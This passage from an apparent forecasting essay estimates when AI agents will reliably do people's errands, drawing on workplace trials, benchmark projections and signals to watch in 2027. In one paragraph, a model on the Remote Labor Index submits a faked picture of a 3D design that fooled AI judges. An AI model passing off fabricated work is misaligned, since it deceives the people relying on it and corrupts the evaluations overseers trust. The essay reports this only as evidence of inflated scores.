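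Evidence from real offices is less encouraging than test scores. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues think ordinary tests overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because companies sometimes train models for them. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A personal assistant's tasks, such as rearranging a dinner, are easier than planning a research project, but people also judge them by whether they are happy with the result.

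Automatic grading can overstate how well agents perform. 新智元 reports that on the Remote Labor Index, AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human reviewers did. In one case the model had submitted a faked picture of a 3D design, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the design itself. If scores on errand tests are similarly inflated, agents are further from 90% than they appear.

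Services could also start blocking more agents. A shop has little reason to block agents that place a handful of its orders, but once they place a tenth, it could lose advertising income. The share of blocked errands might therefore rise as assistants improve, which would make the milestone harder to reach just as the models became good enough. Payment deals such as those with Stripe and Google encourage services to accept agents instead.

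### What to watch for in 2027

Strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 should show fairly soon which pace is right. Starting from 41.7% in December 2026, the three paces imply these scores for the best agent:

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| December 2027 | 67% | 85% | 98% |

The comparison works only if the test and its conditions stay the same. Given the margin of about nine points on a single run, a score of 61% in June would be weak evidence either way, while 85% would be strong evidence for the fast pace. A score that stalls near 90% would be harder to interpret, because faulty tasks could be the cause.

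Other observations would move the estimate for reasons that test scores can't capture:

- An independent study of errands in people's own accounts would be the most informative. If strict completion came within a few points of the simulated tests, the six-month allowance for messy inboxes would be unnecessary. If it came out 20 points lower, the middle date would move well into 2029.
- A deal between Amazon and Meta would make the low figures for blocking more believable. Blocks by airlines or by restaurant booking sites would do the opposite, and would matter more for typical errands.
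- Makers reveal their own confidence through what they let assistants do alone. If Meta stopped asking before Muse sends an email, or any company promised to refund an assistant's mistaken purchases, it would suggest that internal error rates were low. A well-publicised theft by prompt injection could bring the approvals back for a year or more.
- The US tax season will test agents on long jobs with real records. If small-business owners report in April that an agent chased the missing invoices and filed a correct return, Dwarkesh Patel's even odds for 2028 will look too cautious, and so will the middle column.
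- The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 has its own deadline. If leading laboratories still depend on human researchers at the end of the year, and METR's next estimates show no further speed-up, there will be less reason to use the fast pace.
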